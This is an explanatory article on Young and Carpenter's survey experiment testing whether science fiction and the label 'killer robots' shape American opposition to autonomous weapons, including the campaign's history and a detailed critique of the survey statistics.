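# Young and Carpenter's survey experiment on science fiction and public views of killer robots

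## The dispute over killer robots and science fiction

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin L. Young and Charli Carpenter, both of the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, published an experiment on whether Americans oppose autonomous weapons because of films such as *The Terminator*. Neither calling the weapons "killer robots" nor reminding people of science fiction just before the questions made a significant difference to their answers. But people who had seen many science fiction films were more opposed than others, and even more opposed when they got the reminder first.

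An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. A remotely piloted drone doesn't qualify, because a person still chooses what to hit. Young and Carpenter published *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* in the journal International Studies Quarterly and summarised it for general readers at Good Authority, a political science site. By then, people had been arguing for several years about these weapons and what to call them.

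Scientists raised the alarm first, and in 2009 a group of them formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Its co-founder, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, saw no way for a robot to tell combatants from civilians, as the laws of war require. The issue reached a wider public in November 2012 with a 50-page report, *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*. When it launched the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to ban the weapons pre-emptively. The group argued that such machines would lack the human qualities that hold soldiers back from killing civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter. Human Rights Watch (2014) described *Losing Humanity* as the first major civil society report on the subject and said that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist.

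In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and its allies launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots on the steps of Parliament in London. Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for work against landmines, endorsed it, and more than 30 organisations joined within months. It sought a ban that would, in Human Rights Watch's (2020) words, "retain meaningful human control over the use of force". Diplomats began discussing the weapons in Geneva in May 2014. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reported that in November, after a week in which Russia blocked formal negotiations, countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing to make it binding.

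### The scare-tactics charge

Two months before the campaign's launch, the law professor Gregory McNeal published a Forbes column titled "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme". McNeal wrote that Human Rights Watch's approach was "premised on using scare tactics to simplify and amplify messages" about legally, morally and technically complex questions. Carpenter quoted the passage at Duck of Minerva, a blog on world politics, to rebut it. McNeal had also been arguing with Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, who had said that the group wanted policy makers to know how "horrified" the public would be. McNeal replied at Lawfare, a site on national security law, that this "pretty nicely sums up what a fear campaign is all about".

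Others objected to the name "killer robots". *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, called it an "intentionally deceptive term", arguing that "killer" implies a sinister motive and robots have only programs. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks such weapons might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, told the 2014 Geneva meeting that the coalition relied on "pathos" and "hype".

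*The SkyNet factor* (2014), Carpenter's article in Good Authority, sets out the campaigners' answer that military robots were already associated with science fiction before the campaign began. Journalists were illustrating stories about them with *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* as early as 2007. Disarmament groups turned down the scientists' committee's request for help because they expected the hype to make people dismiss the issue as science fiction. By the time the groups launched a campaign, they could not avoid the association and decided to embrace it. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, borrowed the reasoning from a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, pointed out that the campaign had said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator. Its mascot was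 a friendly, unarmed robot called David Wreckham. By Carpenter's account, no campaigner in Geneva mentioned *Terminator* or *Robocop* from the floor, but one of the invited experts opened a slideshow with a picture from *Terminator 2* to show what an "objective" view would avoid.

Campaigners have sometimes used science fiction themselves. In January 2013 Malinowski, acting in a private capacity, made a satirical video from *Terminator* material and posted it on Lawfare, as Carpenter described in Duck of Minerva's *Friday Nerd Blegging* (2013). In 2014 Wareham published "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". Young and Carpenter accept in their 2018 summary that activists use images from popular culture to emphasize their arguments.

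A survey can address the separate question of whether any of it frightens people. Carpenter replied to McNeal that the charge makes sense only if people are more likely to fear the weapons when they are called "killer robots". This seems too narrow, because McNeal's quarrel with Malinowski was partly about horror at the outcomes that campaigners describe, and a vivid description of a machine shooting children could horrify people whatever the machine is called. Comparing names tests the narrower complaint in IEEE Spectrum. It also tests the opposite worry, raised by a reader of Carpenter's post, that comic-book language might lead people to take the weapons less seriously. Carpenter answered that the survey was partly meant to test these two hypotheses against each other.

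### The public conscience

Public feeling about weapons has an unusual standing in law because of the Martens clause, a provision in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 on the conduct of war, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it. Under the clause, civilians and soldiers in cases that no specific rule covers are still protected by general principles of international law, which come from the established usages of nations, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Carpenter quoted the clause in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?* and explained why it was useful to the campaign. Nobody could prove what harm fully autonomous weapons would do, because nobody had yet fielded them, but the campaign could appeal to conscience without that proof.

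Human Rights Watch appealed to the public conscience in *Losing Humanity*. It conceded that there was no consensus, but said that a large number of people found the idea of killer robots "shocking and unacceptable" and that states should take their view into account. Its evidence was anecdotal, and Carpenter set out to fill that gap with a YouGov survey in 2013. Carpenter also made a stronger legal claim than Human Rights Watch, writing that international law requires American policy makers to take American opinion into account. Lawyers disagree about this, and on a modest reading the Martens clause only confirms that customary law still binds states where a treaty is silent. Carpenter conceded that the diplomats who wrote of a public conscience probably meant that of the whole world, which a survey of Americans can't measure.

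The origin of the public's fear matters to this argument. If Americans recoil from the weapons because they think that only a person should decide to kill a person, the campaign can present their answers as evidence of conscience. Opponents of a ban can tell diplomats to discount the polls if people are instead picturing Skynet, the malevolent computer network in the *Terminator* films. The two cases can overlap, since people pick up moral convictions from stories. But critics of the campaign made a claim about cause and effect when they said that the public has seen too many films.

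### How fiction might move politics

International relations scholars Iver Neumann and Daniel Nexon had already distinguished several effects of fiction on politics in their introduction to a 2006 collection on Harry Potter and world politics. Fiction may *inform* people by giving them loose background knowledge that they bring to a political question. It may *determine* a policy when policymakers know so little about a subject that they rely on a story instead. It may *naturalise* an idea by making it familiar before any politician proposes it. And it may *enable* political action by lending "metaphorical strength" to the appeal of a policy. With autonomous weapons, enabling would work roughly like this: a listener who has seen a film about killer robots finds a campaigner's argument more persuasive when it uses the term "killer robot" than when it uses the language of a military manual.

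In a discussion of the typology at Duck of Minerva, Carpenter was not sure how to tell enabling from naturalising in practice, but did see what evidence an enabling effect would require. An informing effect can be found in the way a speaker frames an argument, while finding an enabling effect means checking whether the argument resonates with the audience. Young and Carpenter wrote in 2018 that nobody had really tested this, and gave that as their reason for running the experiment.

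The psychology behind it comes from J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, whose 2017 article in the same journal introduced the term "synthetic experiences" to the study of foreign policy. They propose that a film or novel leaves behind a mental construct that works much like a memory or something learned from a textbook, contrary to the common-sense view that audiences keep the facts in a story and discard the fiction. In their view, this construct affects later judgments and can displace factual information, because a story makes even an unprecedented event feel natural. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *How Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* reproduces their main example. Ronald Reagan prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit with Mikhail Gorbachev by reading *Red Storm Rising*, Clancy's novel of a conventional war between the Soviet Union and the West. On their account,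 the book helped persuade Reagan that American conventional superiority made nuclear weapons unnecessary and even dangerous. Reagan then recommended it to Margaret Thatcher.

The story is weak evidence that the novel influenced Reagan. He had talked about abolishing nuclear weapons for years before it came out, and we can't know how the summit would have gone if he hadn't read it. The influence of the *Terminator* films is hard to establish for the same reason. ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, quotes the weapons analyst Paul Scharre wondering how the debate would have gone if James Cameron had never made them, and whether people would fear autonomous lethal machines at all. The essayist Ed Finn, writing in the New York Times the same year, was more certain that such stories do harm.

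It is also unclear which way the films should influence opinion. In *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, Carpenter (2013) argued that American robot fiction varies a great deal and that plenty of it is not about a machine uprising. Someone who has watched many robots on screen has also seen loyal and likeable ones. Carpenter thought it more interesting to ask why the uprising had become the politically salient image when Hollywood offered so many others, and suspected that unease about machines that kill came first and made that image salient.

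Carpenter's published work looked for these effects among the campaigners before it turned to the public. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016), published in Perspectives on Politics, set out to explore and extend existing theories of how science fiction affects real politics. It drew on in-depth interviews with leading advocates and observation of the campaign's main events, in a field that had rarely used observational data of any kind. Carpenter had already argued at Good Authority in 2014 that the campaigners were not reacting to films but had come to the subject through military robotics and the laws of war.

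Fiction still served as a social lubricant in their world, a role Carpenter proposed adding to the typology. Lawyers, officers and activists who disagree about matters of life and death trade jokes about Cylons, the robots of *Battlestar Galactica*, which eases the tension and reminds them that they belong to the same nerdy circle. Malinowski's video, addressed to opponents in a legal debate, had suggested the idea to Carpenter in 2013. Fiction could also hinder the campaigners. The clearest case is the disarmament groups' early refusal to touch the issue, because the films meant that anyone who made an argument about the real weapons risked ridicule.

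Interviews have a weakness here because campaigners accused of spreading Hollywood paranoia have good reason to deny that Hollywood influenced them, and may believe their own denials. Observing meetings helps, since it records what people did as well as what they said about themselves. Neither method covers ordinary voters who hear the phrase "killer robots" on the news.

### How a survey experiment works

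A survey experiment is a survey that randomly assigns each person one version of the questions. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people about a weapon, and a random half read the words "killer robots" while the others read a neutral military term. Because the split is random, the two halves should be alike in age, politics, taste in films and everything else, apart from chance differences. If one half is clearly more hostile to the weapon, the wording is the only systematic difference that could explain it.

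Statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck alone is likely to produce. With 500 people in each half of a survey and opinion fairly evenly divided, the gap between the halves will be no more than about six percentage points in 19 surveys out of 20 if the wording has no effect. Researchers call a gap "significant" when it is larger than luck would usually produce. If a gap is not significant, the wording may have no effect, or its effect may be too small for a survey of that size to detect.

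In priming, which uses the same method, the researcher varies what comes before the question. One half of the respondents might answer questions about films and then about weapons, while the other half gets the weapons questions first. The films are fresh in the first half's minds, so if fiction influences their view of the weapons, the reminder should make that influence show in their answers. Priming measures the effect of the reminder, but it can't measure how the films affected people over the previous thirty years, because both halves grew up with the same films.

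Researchers call it an interaction when an effect appears only, or more strongly, in some people. In an invented example, 50 percent of people who have seen few science fiction films oppose a weapon without the reminder and 52 percent oppose it with the reminder. Among people who have seen many, the figures are 60 and 72 percent. The reminder raises opposition by 2 points in the first group and 12 in the second, so the interaction is the difference, 10 points. Detecting an interaction takes far more respondents than detecting a simple effect, because it requires comparing four smaller groups. If the 1,000 respondents fell into four groups of 250, chance alone could produce an apparent interaction of about 12 points, so the 10-point interaction in this example could be mistaken for chance.

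Such a comparison is also only partly randomized, because the computer assigns the reminder at random but people choose which films they watch. Those who have seen a dozen films about robots may be younger, more often male, more interested in technology, or more worried about machines to begin with, and any of these differences could explain why a reminder affects them more.

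## Testing the name "killer robots" and the order of the questions

Carpenter first tested the name on the public in May 2013, the month after the campaign's launch. Over three days, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American adults two questions online, as part of a regular survey that many clients share. A press release from Carpenter's university, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), called these people a random sample, which isn't quite accurate. YouGov chose them from people who had signed up to answer surveys, so that the group would resemble the adult population. According to Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), it matched them on eleven characteristics, from age and income to ideology and military status. The group could still differ from the country in other ways, so the overall percentages should be read with some caution.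 The wording test is safer, because each person read a randomly chosen version.

For the first question, respondents read that a human controller pilots a drone remotely, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could choose targets and fire "without a human in the loop". They then said how they felt about the trend toward using such weapons in war. Carpenter explained in the comments under the first report of the results, on Duck of Minerva, that the survey was meant to get people thinking about future autonomous weapons, not drones. The second question was about a campaign for a global treaty "requiring human involvement in all decisions to take human life", and respondents said how strongly they would support or oppose it.

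| Answer | Using the weapons in war | The campaign for a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly in favour | 10% | 33% |
| Somewhat in favour | 16% | 20% |
| Somewhat opposed | 16% | 9% |
| Strongly opposed | 39% | 10% |
| Not sure | 18% | 28% |

Fifty-five percent opposed the weapons, most of them strongly, and 26 percent favoured them. Fifty-three percent supported the campaign, 19 percent opposed it, and more than a quarter were unsure. Opposition to the weapons ran across the political spectrum and was strongest on the far left and the far right. The press release also reported that 73 percent of active-duty military personnel were opposed. That figure probably comes from very few people, because active-duty troops make up less than one percent of American adults and a representative sample of 1,000 would include only a handful.

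### Two words in the first question, a name in the second

For each question, Carpenter split the sample in half and changed only one phrase between the halves. In the first question, 500 people gave their view of "completely autonomous robotic weapons" and the other 500 gave their view of "completely autonomous lethal robots". In the second, 500 read about "a campaign to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons" and 500 read about "the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots".

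On Duck of Minerva, Carpenter described the first contrast as "dry military jargon" versus language that presents robots "as agents, as soldiers rather than weapons". Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public* (2015) later identified two sources of bias in polls about robots: stirring up moral emotions before people answer, and framing a machine as a person. The phrase "lethal robots" could plausibly do some of both, so there was good reason to test it.

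But the two wordings differed less than Carpenter's description suggests. Both groups had just read about "robotic weapons" that fire with no human in the loop, so even the supposedly dry version mentioned robots and the most disturbing fact about them. Only the end of the question differed, with one group reading "robotic weapons in war" and the other "lethal robots in war".

In the wording printed on the results sheet, only the second question varied the term "killer robot", and it did so as part of an organisation's name, although the same sheet lists both questions as varying the term. Nobody in the 2013 survey said how they felt about using "killer robots" in war. The people who saw that phrase were judging a campaign, and the same sentence described its goal in words that few people would object to. Someone could find the name silly and still want a human involved in every decision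 to kill. The second question therefore fairly tests whether the name wins or loses supporters for the campaign, but it tests only rather indirectly whether the name makes people afraid of the weapons.

Carpenter found that the changes of wording had "almost no effect" on either question, and any difference was within the survey's margin of error. Carpenter concluded that people fear killer robots because the machines themselves are scary, and said in the press release, "People are scared by the idea of removing humans from the loop." The experiment gives no sign that the label caused the opposition, but it can't show that the missing human did, because every respondent read about weapons with no human in the loop. Carpenter's evidence that the missing human mattered came from the reasons respondents wrote down.

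### The 2018 study

Young and Carpenter added questions about films. According to their Good Authority summary, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans answered questions about autonomous weapons and marked which films they had seen on a list of hit Hollywood films and franchises. The list included several films and television shows with killer robots.

Young and Carpenter's study combined two experiments, one on wording and one on question order. They varied whether the weapons were called "killer robots", and they had half of the sample go through the film list before the weapons questions and the other half afterwards.

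If wording and question order were randomized separately, the 1,000 respondents fell into four groups of about 250: neutral wording with the film questions first, neutral wording with the film questions last, and the same two orders with "killer robots". To test the wording, a researcher compares the two neutral groups with the two "killer robots" groups, each side having about the same number of people who got the film questions first. To test the order, the researcher compares the two groups that got the film questions first with the two that got them last. Each comparison uses all 1,000 people, with about 500 on each side.

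Young and Carpenter report that neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. They write that the new study gave the same result as an earlier exploratory analysis, in which people "did not oppose autonomous weapons" that went by the campaigners' name. This can't be literally true, since most people opposed the weapons under every name in 2013, so they must mean that the name did not make people *more* opposed. They conclude that the campaigners' name is unlikely to be responsible for the high level of public opposition.

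Young and Carpenter add that the wording result held when they used statistical techniques to check whether some other factor was influencing attitudes. Such a check does less in a randomized experiment than elsewhere, because random assignment already makes the groups alike on average and leaves only chance differences to remove. The adjustment can make the estimate slightly more precise. If age, party and education together account for a tenth of the variation in people's answers, adjusting for them shrinks the uncertainty by about a twentieth.

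Young and Carpenter's public summary omits the survey date, the answer scale, the exact wordings, and the statistical models and their coefficients, which would show the size and direction of each estimated effect. Without the coefficients, "no significant effect" could describe a gap of zero or of five points, and that difference matters when weighing the scare-tactics charge.

They also don't say whether the 1,000 people in the 2018 report are the same 1,000 people from 2013. The sample size is the same, and "earlier exploratory analysis" could mean either a first look at the same answers or a separate survey. If Young and Carpenter questioned new people, they repeated the wording test and got the same result, which makes it much more believable. If they reanalyzed the 2013 data with better methods, the result still rests on one sample, and any chance differences between the groups in that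 sample affect both reports.

### What "no significant effect" rules out

The size of the sample puts a limit on what either test can establish. As an illustration, take two groups of 500 people and suppose that 55 percent of the public opposes the weapons, as in 2013. The standard error, the typical amount by which luck alone pushes the two groups apart, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 500 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 500) ≈ 0.031,

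or about 3.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent interval, which reaches about 6 points either side of the gap that the researcher observes. If the two groups came out exactly equal, the data would still be compatible with a name that raises opposition by 6 points, or one that lowers it by 6.

This calculation leaves out survey weights, which pollsters use to correct for groups that are underrepresented in the sample. Weights usually widen the interval. The 2013 survey's published margin of error was 3.6 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of 1,000. If weighting explains the difference, the interval for a comparison of two halves of the sample grows from about 6 points either way to about 7.

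That 3.6-point margin was also wrong for Carpenter's comparison, because it applies to a single percentage in the full sample. The margin for a gap between two halves of the sample is 6 points. The mistake doesn't affect the claim that the wording had no significant effect, since a gap within 3.6 points is also within 6. But it could mislead anyone who reads "within the margin of error" as "no more than 3.6 points". If the observed gap had been 3 points, the true effect could have been as large as 9.

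A modest effect could easily have gone undetected. If the words "killer robots" raised opposition by 5 points, an experiment with 500 people in each group would produce a significant result only a little more than a third of the time. Measuring the effect to within 2 points either way would take about 4,750 people in each group, or 9,500 in all.

The tests are still useful. The scare-tactics charge can explain why most Americans oppose the weapons only if the name has a large effect, and these results make an effect that large very unlikely. If the name had added 6 points in 2013, opposition would have been about 52 percent among people who read the neutral words and 58 percent among the rest, far ahead of support in both groups. The most important evidence comes from the 500 people who read "robotic weapons" and not "lethal robots". They opposed the weapons at nearly the same rate as the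 others, so the more alarming label can't account for their opposition.

A smaller effect might still matter in politics. Five points would help a campaign with 53 percent support, and a government looking for a reason to discount the polls could cite an effect of that size. Young and Carpenter would have needed to survey more people to rule it out, or at least to state in advance how small an effect they would treat as negligible.

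### A weak dose of fiction

Another objection is that the tests gave people too little fiction to work with. In the wording test, respondents read a short phrase inside a longer question. In the question-order test, they read titles and marked the ones they had seen, with no pictures, clips or plots. Reading a list of titles probably affects people less than watching a film. Only some of the titles featured killer robots, and even those don't all portray them simply as a threat. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*, note that the Terminator of the second film protects its human companions, obeys orders and uses force with superhuman precision. A respondent who remembered that machine might become less worried. In a passage of the 2018 article that Bode and colleagues quote, Young and Carpenter themselves tell researchers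 to look at "how audiences receive and understand the media that they consume", but marking a title as seen doesn't show what a person took from the film.

Most respondents also knew the imagery before the survey began. The first *Terminator* film came out in 1984, and American adults in the 2010s could connect armed robots with it without prompting. The neutral wording may have been enough to bring the film to mind, since the film is largely about a weapon that picks its own targets and fires on them. One undecided respondent in 2013, explaining the answer in the survey's comment box, worried about "the terminator in real life", as Carpenter reported in openDemocracy. If people in both halves were already thinking of films, the label and the list would have had no further effect, and the researchers would have found no difference even if films were the main reason for everyone's opposition.

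This is a serious problem for any claim that the study showed science fiction has no influence. Young and Carpenter come close to making that claim when they write that killer robot fiction "doesn't have any significant effect on the general population". They found that an extra reminder has no significant effect on a population that already knows the stories. To learn how the stories themselves affected people's views, they would need to study people who had never encountered them, and there can't be many such people in the United States.

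The objection does much less damage to the wording test as an answer to the campaign's critics. They complained that campaigners were using the label on an audience that had already grown up with *The Terminator*, so a sample of people who know the films is the right one for testing that complaint. If the label adds nothing because everyone has already made the connection, then campaigners did not frighten the public by using it. A phrase in a survey question is weak exposure, but it does expose respondents to the label in dispute.

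Surveys can shift people's answers about autonomous weapons. In a 2016 reply to the political scientist Michael Horowitz on Duck of Minerva, Carpenter discussed an experiment in which opposition fell somewhat when respondents were told to assume that the weapons would protect American troops and work better than the alternatives. Carpenter thought this was a poor way to measure the public conscience, but the result is useful for interpreting the wording test. It suggests that people respond to claims about what a weapon will do, even though changing its name has little effect on their answers.

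The critics could better reply that a campaign reaches people through months of headlines rather than one survey question, and the name may well have mattered there. Carpenter wrote in 2013 that the term did seem to affect media coverage, and told a reader that, judging by conversations with people in the campaign, the label "was always more about engaging the media". A catchy name could bring more articles, many with a picture of a Terminator at the top, and readers who had never thought about the subject might form their first opinion from them. Neither test can detect such an effect, because the articles reached people in both halves. In openDemocracy Carpenter claimed that the survey "goes some way toward disproving" the idea that the campaign had fed a climate of fear with its name and its "roboapocalyptic imagery". That claim goes too far about the imagery, since the wording test contained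 none.

The date of the 2013 survey supports Carpenter's view that the groups were "channeling popular concern", not manufacturing it, more than the wording test does. YouGov asked its questions only weeks after the campaign's launch and about six months after *Losing Humanity*. It's hard to believe that a new coalition of charities had by then persuaded a majority of Americans to oppose a weapon that most of them had probably never considered. Carpenter's view looks right for May 2013, but it can't be applied to a later survey without knowing how much of the coverage people had seen by then.

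Finally, opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Carpenter took the 2013 result to mean that the name didn't do much either way. But if the name raised opposition by 10 points in half of the public and lowered it by 10 in the other half, the two groups in the survey would still show equal opposition. The same goes for the film list. A researcher can check for this only by dividing the sample into kinds of people who might react differently. When Young and Carpenter divided theirs by how much science fiction people had seen, the order of the questions did make a difference among the heaviest viewers.

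## Film viewing and opposition to autonomous weapons

Young and Carpenter used the same checklist to measure film viewing and to remind respondents of science fiction. Respondents who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the trend toward autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger when the checklist came before the weapons questions. This finding is the "Yes" in Young and Carpenter's answer, "Yes and No", to the question in their title. They write in Good Authority that it "only happened with the most fluent science-fiction buffs" in the sample, which may refer only to the reminder's effect or also to the link between viewing and opposition.

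A checklist is a sensible way to measure viewing, since most people know whether they have seen *The Terminator* but few could say how many hours of science fiction they watch. However, someone who half-watched a film once gets the same score for it as someone who watches it every year. And because the list consisted of hits, people with high scores may be those who see every big release, whatever the genre. If the killer robots affect opposition, having seen the films that feature them should predict opposition better than having seen the others.

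### The reminder and the viewing in one equation

A simple model of the result is

opposition = a + b(primed) + c(viewing) + d(primed × viewing).

In the simplest version, "primed" is 1 for people who got the film list first and 0 for the rest, and "viewing" is 1 for heavy viewers and 0 for light ones. The level of opposition among light viewers who were not primed is *a*, and *b* is how much priming adds to opposition among light viewers. The gap in opposition between heavy and light viewers who were not primed is *c*. The interaction, *d*, is how much more priming adds for heavy viewers than for light ones.

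In this invented example, the reminder does nothing to light viewers and a great deal to heavy ones:

| Share opposed (invented figures) | Film list last | Film list first |
|---|---|---|
| Light viewers | 50% | 50% |
| Heavy viewers | 60% | 80% |

Here *a* is 50, *b* is 0, *c* is 10 and *d* is 20. If heavy viewers make up 15 percent of the sample, the reminder raises opposition across the whole sample by 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. A survey of 1,000 people would usually miss an effect of that size, so the priming effect could be large among fans even though it is not significant overall.

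Researchers can also enter viewing as the number of titles seen. Then *b* is the reminder's effect on someone who has seen none, and *d* is the change in that effect with each extra film, which is assumed to be constant. If the average effect is zero, a reminder that raises opposition among people who have seen many films must then lower it among people who have seen few. For example, with an average of five films and a *d* of 2 points per film, *b* would have to be −10 points. Young and Carpenter instead describe an effect only at the top of the scale. To establish that pattern, a researcher would have to estimate the reminder's effect separately at several levels of viewing.

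### Who watches these films

The experiment randomly assigned the reminder but not film viewing. The equation can therefore show that the reminder has a larger effect on fans, but not that watching the films caused the difference. The coefficient *c* could be positive even if the films never changed anyone's mind.

Question order may also have affected who counted as a heavy viewer. Half of the respondents filled in the checklist after thinking about autonomous weapons, which may have reminded them of robot films they had seen. If so, the heavy viewers in the two halves would be slightly different kinds of people, and random assignment would not fully protect the comparison between them. The effect is probably small, and comparing the average number of titles marked in each half would reveal it.

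Age and sex may weaken the observed link between film viewing and opposition rather than explain it. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) cites national surveys showing that men and younger people are more positive about AI than women and older people. If science fiction fans are more often young men, which seems likely, their age and sex should make them less hostile to autonomous machines. Adjusting for these traits would then make the link stronger. This assumes that people feel about weapons as they do about AI in general. Carpenter's 2013 survey gives some reason to doubt that, since opposition to the weapons was similar at all ages and in both sexes.

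Education could explain more of the link. Graduates are also more favourable to AI in general, but in 2013 the more educated respondents were more opposed to autonomous weapons, as were those who followed the news most closely. If such people also see more films, that could produce the association Young and Carpenter found even if the films didn't influence their views. An interest in technology could have the same effect by leading people both to the films and to articles about military robots, although it could equally make them enthusiastic about such robots.

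People who are already uneasy about machines that act on their own may also choose these films, perhaps because they enjoy stories that dramatise the worry. A list of such films might then remind them of their unease. A survey that questions people once can't establish whether the unease or the viewing came first.

Researchers can adjust for age, education and other measured traits by adding them to the equation, but this helps less with the interaction than with *c*. Suppose that reminders work better on people who follow the news, and that heavy viewers follow it more. The reminder would then have a larger effect on heavy viewers even if the films were irrelevant, and adding news-following as a single term would not fix this. Researchers would also need a term for primed × news-following, and a similar one for every other trait that might change how people react to the reminder, which is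 impossible for traits that were not measured.

### The cost of a small subgroup

Even the part of the result that rests on random assignment is imprecise. Suppose that heavy viewers are 15 percent of the 1,000 respondents. That makes 150 people, of whom about 75 got the list first and 75 got it last. Luck alone could easily put a gap of 16 points between two groups that small. The 850 lighter viewers form two groups of 425, with a margin of about 7 points. The interaction carries the uncertainty of both comparisons. If 55 percent of people oppose the weapons, its standard error is

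√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/75 + 1/75 + 1/425 + 1/425)) ≈ 0.088,

and the 95 percent interval reaches about 17 points either way. An estimated interaction of 20 points, as in the invented example, would be compatible with anything from 3 points to 37.

Statistically significant estimates from small subgroups also tend to be too large. If the true interaction were 10 points, a survey of this size would detect it only about a fifth of the time. An estimate would have to be at least 17 points to be significant, so it would overstate the true effect by more than two-thirds. Young and Carpenter write of a "strong effect" among fans, but an estimate from so few people is a poor guide to how strong the effect is.

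The result can also depend on the cutoff for counting someone as a heavy viewer. A researcher who compares the top tenth of viewers with everyone else, then the top fifth, then the top quarter, has three chances of finding a significant difference. Choosing the cutoff before looking at the data prevents this. The overall link between viewing and opposition can be estimated more precisely, because comparing 150 heavy viewers with 850 others, regardless of question order, gives a margin of error of about 9 points. But respondents were not randomly assigned to be heavy viewers.

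### Fans in other surveys

Other surveys often find that science fiction fans are less hostile to new technology, which suggests that watching science fiction does not simply make people fear machines. In *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) used almost the same measure as Young and Carpenter, asking people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Among 287 respondents, those who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes to robots. The correlation was modest (−0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of the variation in attitudes. The list included both menacing and likeable robots, but the only individual films with a significant link to attitudes were *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, all of which portray robots sympathetically.

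Riek and colleagues' sample was far from typical, since they recruited 132 of the respondents at a London screening event for *Blade Runner*, where guests came in costume, and the rest online. They also suggest that people who enjoy science fiction may already have been interested in technology, which raises the same kind of doubt about their result as about Young and Carpenter's.

Other surveys link science fiction viewing to support for therapeutic cloning, gene editing and robotic space probes. In an online survey of 1,015 American adults in February 2024, people who watched more science fiction were also more supportive of two technologies that don't exist yet: uploading human minds to computers, and terraforming, which means remaking other planets so that humans could live there. Each step up a four-step viewing scale was associated with 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and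 0.16 points more for terraforming, on a scale from 0 to 4. Frequent viewers also thought terraforming was more likely to happen, but not mind uploading. Immersion mediated the link between viewing and support for terraforming: frequent viewers were more absorbed in what they watched, and absorbed viewers were more supportive. These answers came from a single survey, so enthusiasm for such projects may have led people to watch science fiction.

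The evidence on AI itself is more mixed and comes from a better design. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They scored support for AI from 0 to 4, using questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. Surveying the same people twice let them test whether science fiction viewing in March predicted a change in support by the autumn, a link that would be harder to explain by wary people having chosen the films. They found no overall relationship between viewing and either support in March or the later change in support.

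Viewing did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who regularly followed technology news, frequent science fiction viewers had a predicted autumn score of 2.89, against 2.30 for non-viewers. Among people who never followed such news, the scores were 2.40 and 2.33. Conversation had the opposite effect, with frequent viewers scoring 1.77 if they regularly talked about new technology and 2.65 if they never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that technology news, which mostly presented AI as progress, made the menacing films look far-fetched to fans, while people's conversations focused on those films because they are more dramatic. The pattern for conversation resembles Young and Carpenter's, since talking with friends could serve as a natural reminder of the films. But these interactions, together with one between news and talk, explained less than one additional percent of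 the variation in opinion, so they support only tentative conclusions.

### Friendly robots with guns

Part of the disagreement may arise because people were judging different things. Someone can like robots and look forward to terraforming Mars while objecting to a machine that decides whom to kill. Films also portray armed robots both favourably and unfavourably. At Duck of Minerva, Carpenter listed some that film-makers want audiences to root for. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, carries a sidearm and by Carpenter's count kills five people in a single film, but he also paints pictures and strokes his pet cat. R2-D2 of *Star Wars* has fought on the front lines and has an arm that delivers electric shocks. The list also includes Optimus Prime of *Transformers* and Athena, a Cylon in *Battlestar Galactica* who gets a uniform and a gun from the humans.

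Some of Carpenter's readers were not persuaded. One pointed out that good killer robots are often good only because they kill bad ones, which leaves killer robots looking bad on balance. Another saw most of these characters as variations on Pinocchio, excused because they want to be human. The wording of a question may also affect which robots heavy viewers think of. They could think of *Wall-E* when asked about living with robots, and of *The Terminator* when asked about weapons that choose their own targets. That would reconcile Riek and colleagues' result with Young and Carpenter's, though participants in neither study reported which robots they had in mind.

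Bode and colleagues asked people directly about the influence of stories about AI in war. In the winter of 2022–23 they surveyed about 500 people each in France, India, Japan and the United States, and described four kinds of story. Respondents were most familiar with the one in which AI produces smarter weapons that can attack or protect the people who made them. They also chose it as an influence on their thinking more often than the story of a machine uprising. In India, 57 percent of respondents said popular culture had influenced their views on regulating autonomous weapons, as did 51 percent in the United States and 39 percent in France. In Japan, 51 percent were unsure.

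These figures can't show whether fiction changed anyone's view. Bode and colleagues state that their design "does not aim at generalisability and causality", and they make no firm judgement about how much stories affect attitudes to regulation. When they asked people to explain the influence, 42 percent of Americans and 76 percent of Japanese said they didn't know. A "yes" answer also doesn't show whether fiction made someone more supportive of autonomous weapons or more opposed. Indians were the most likely to report an influence, but they were also the most positive about military AI, and in a 2020 Ipsos poll 56 percent of Indians supported autonomous weapons.

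### Assigning the fiction by chance

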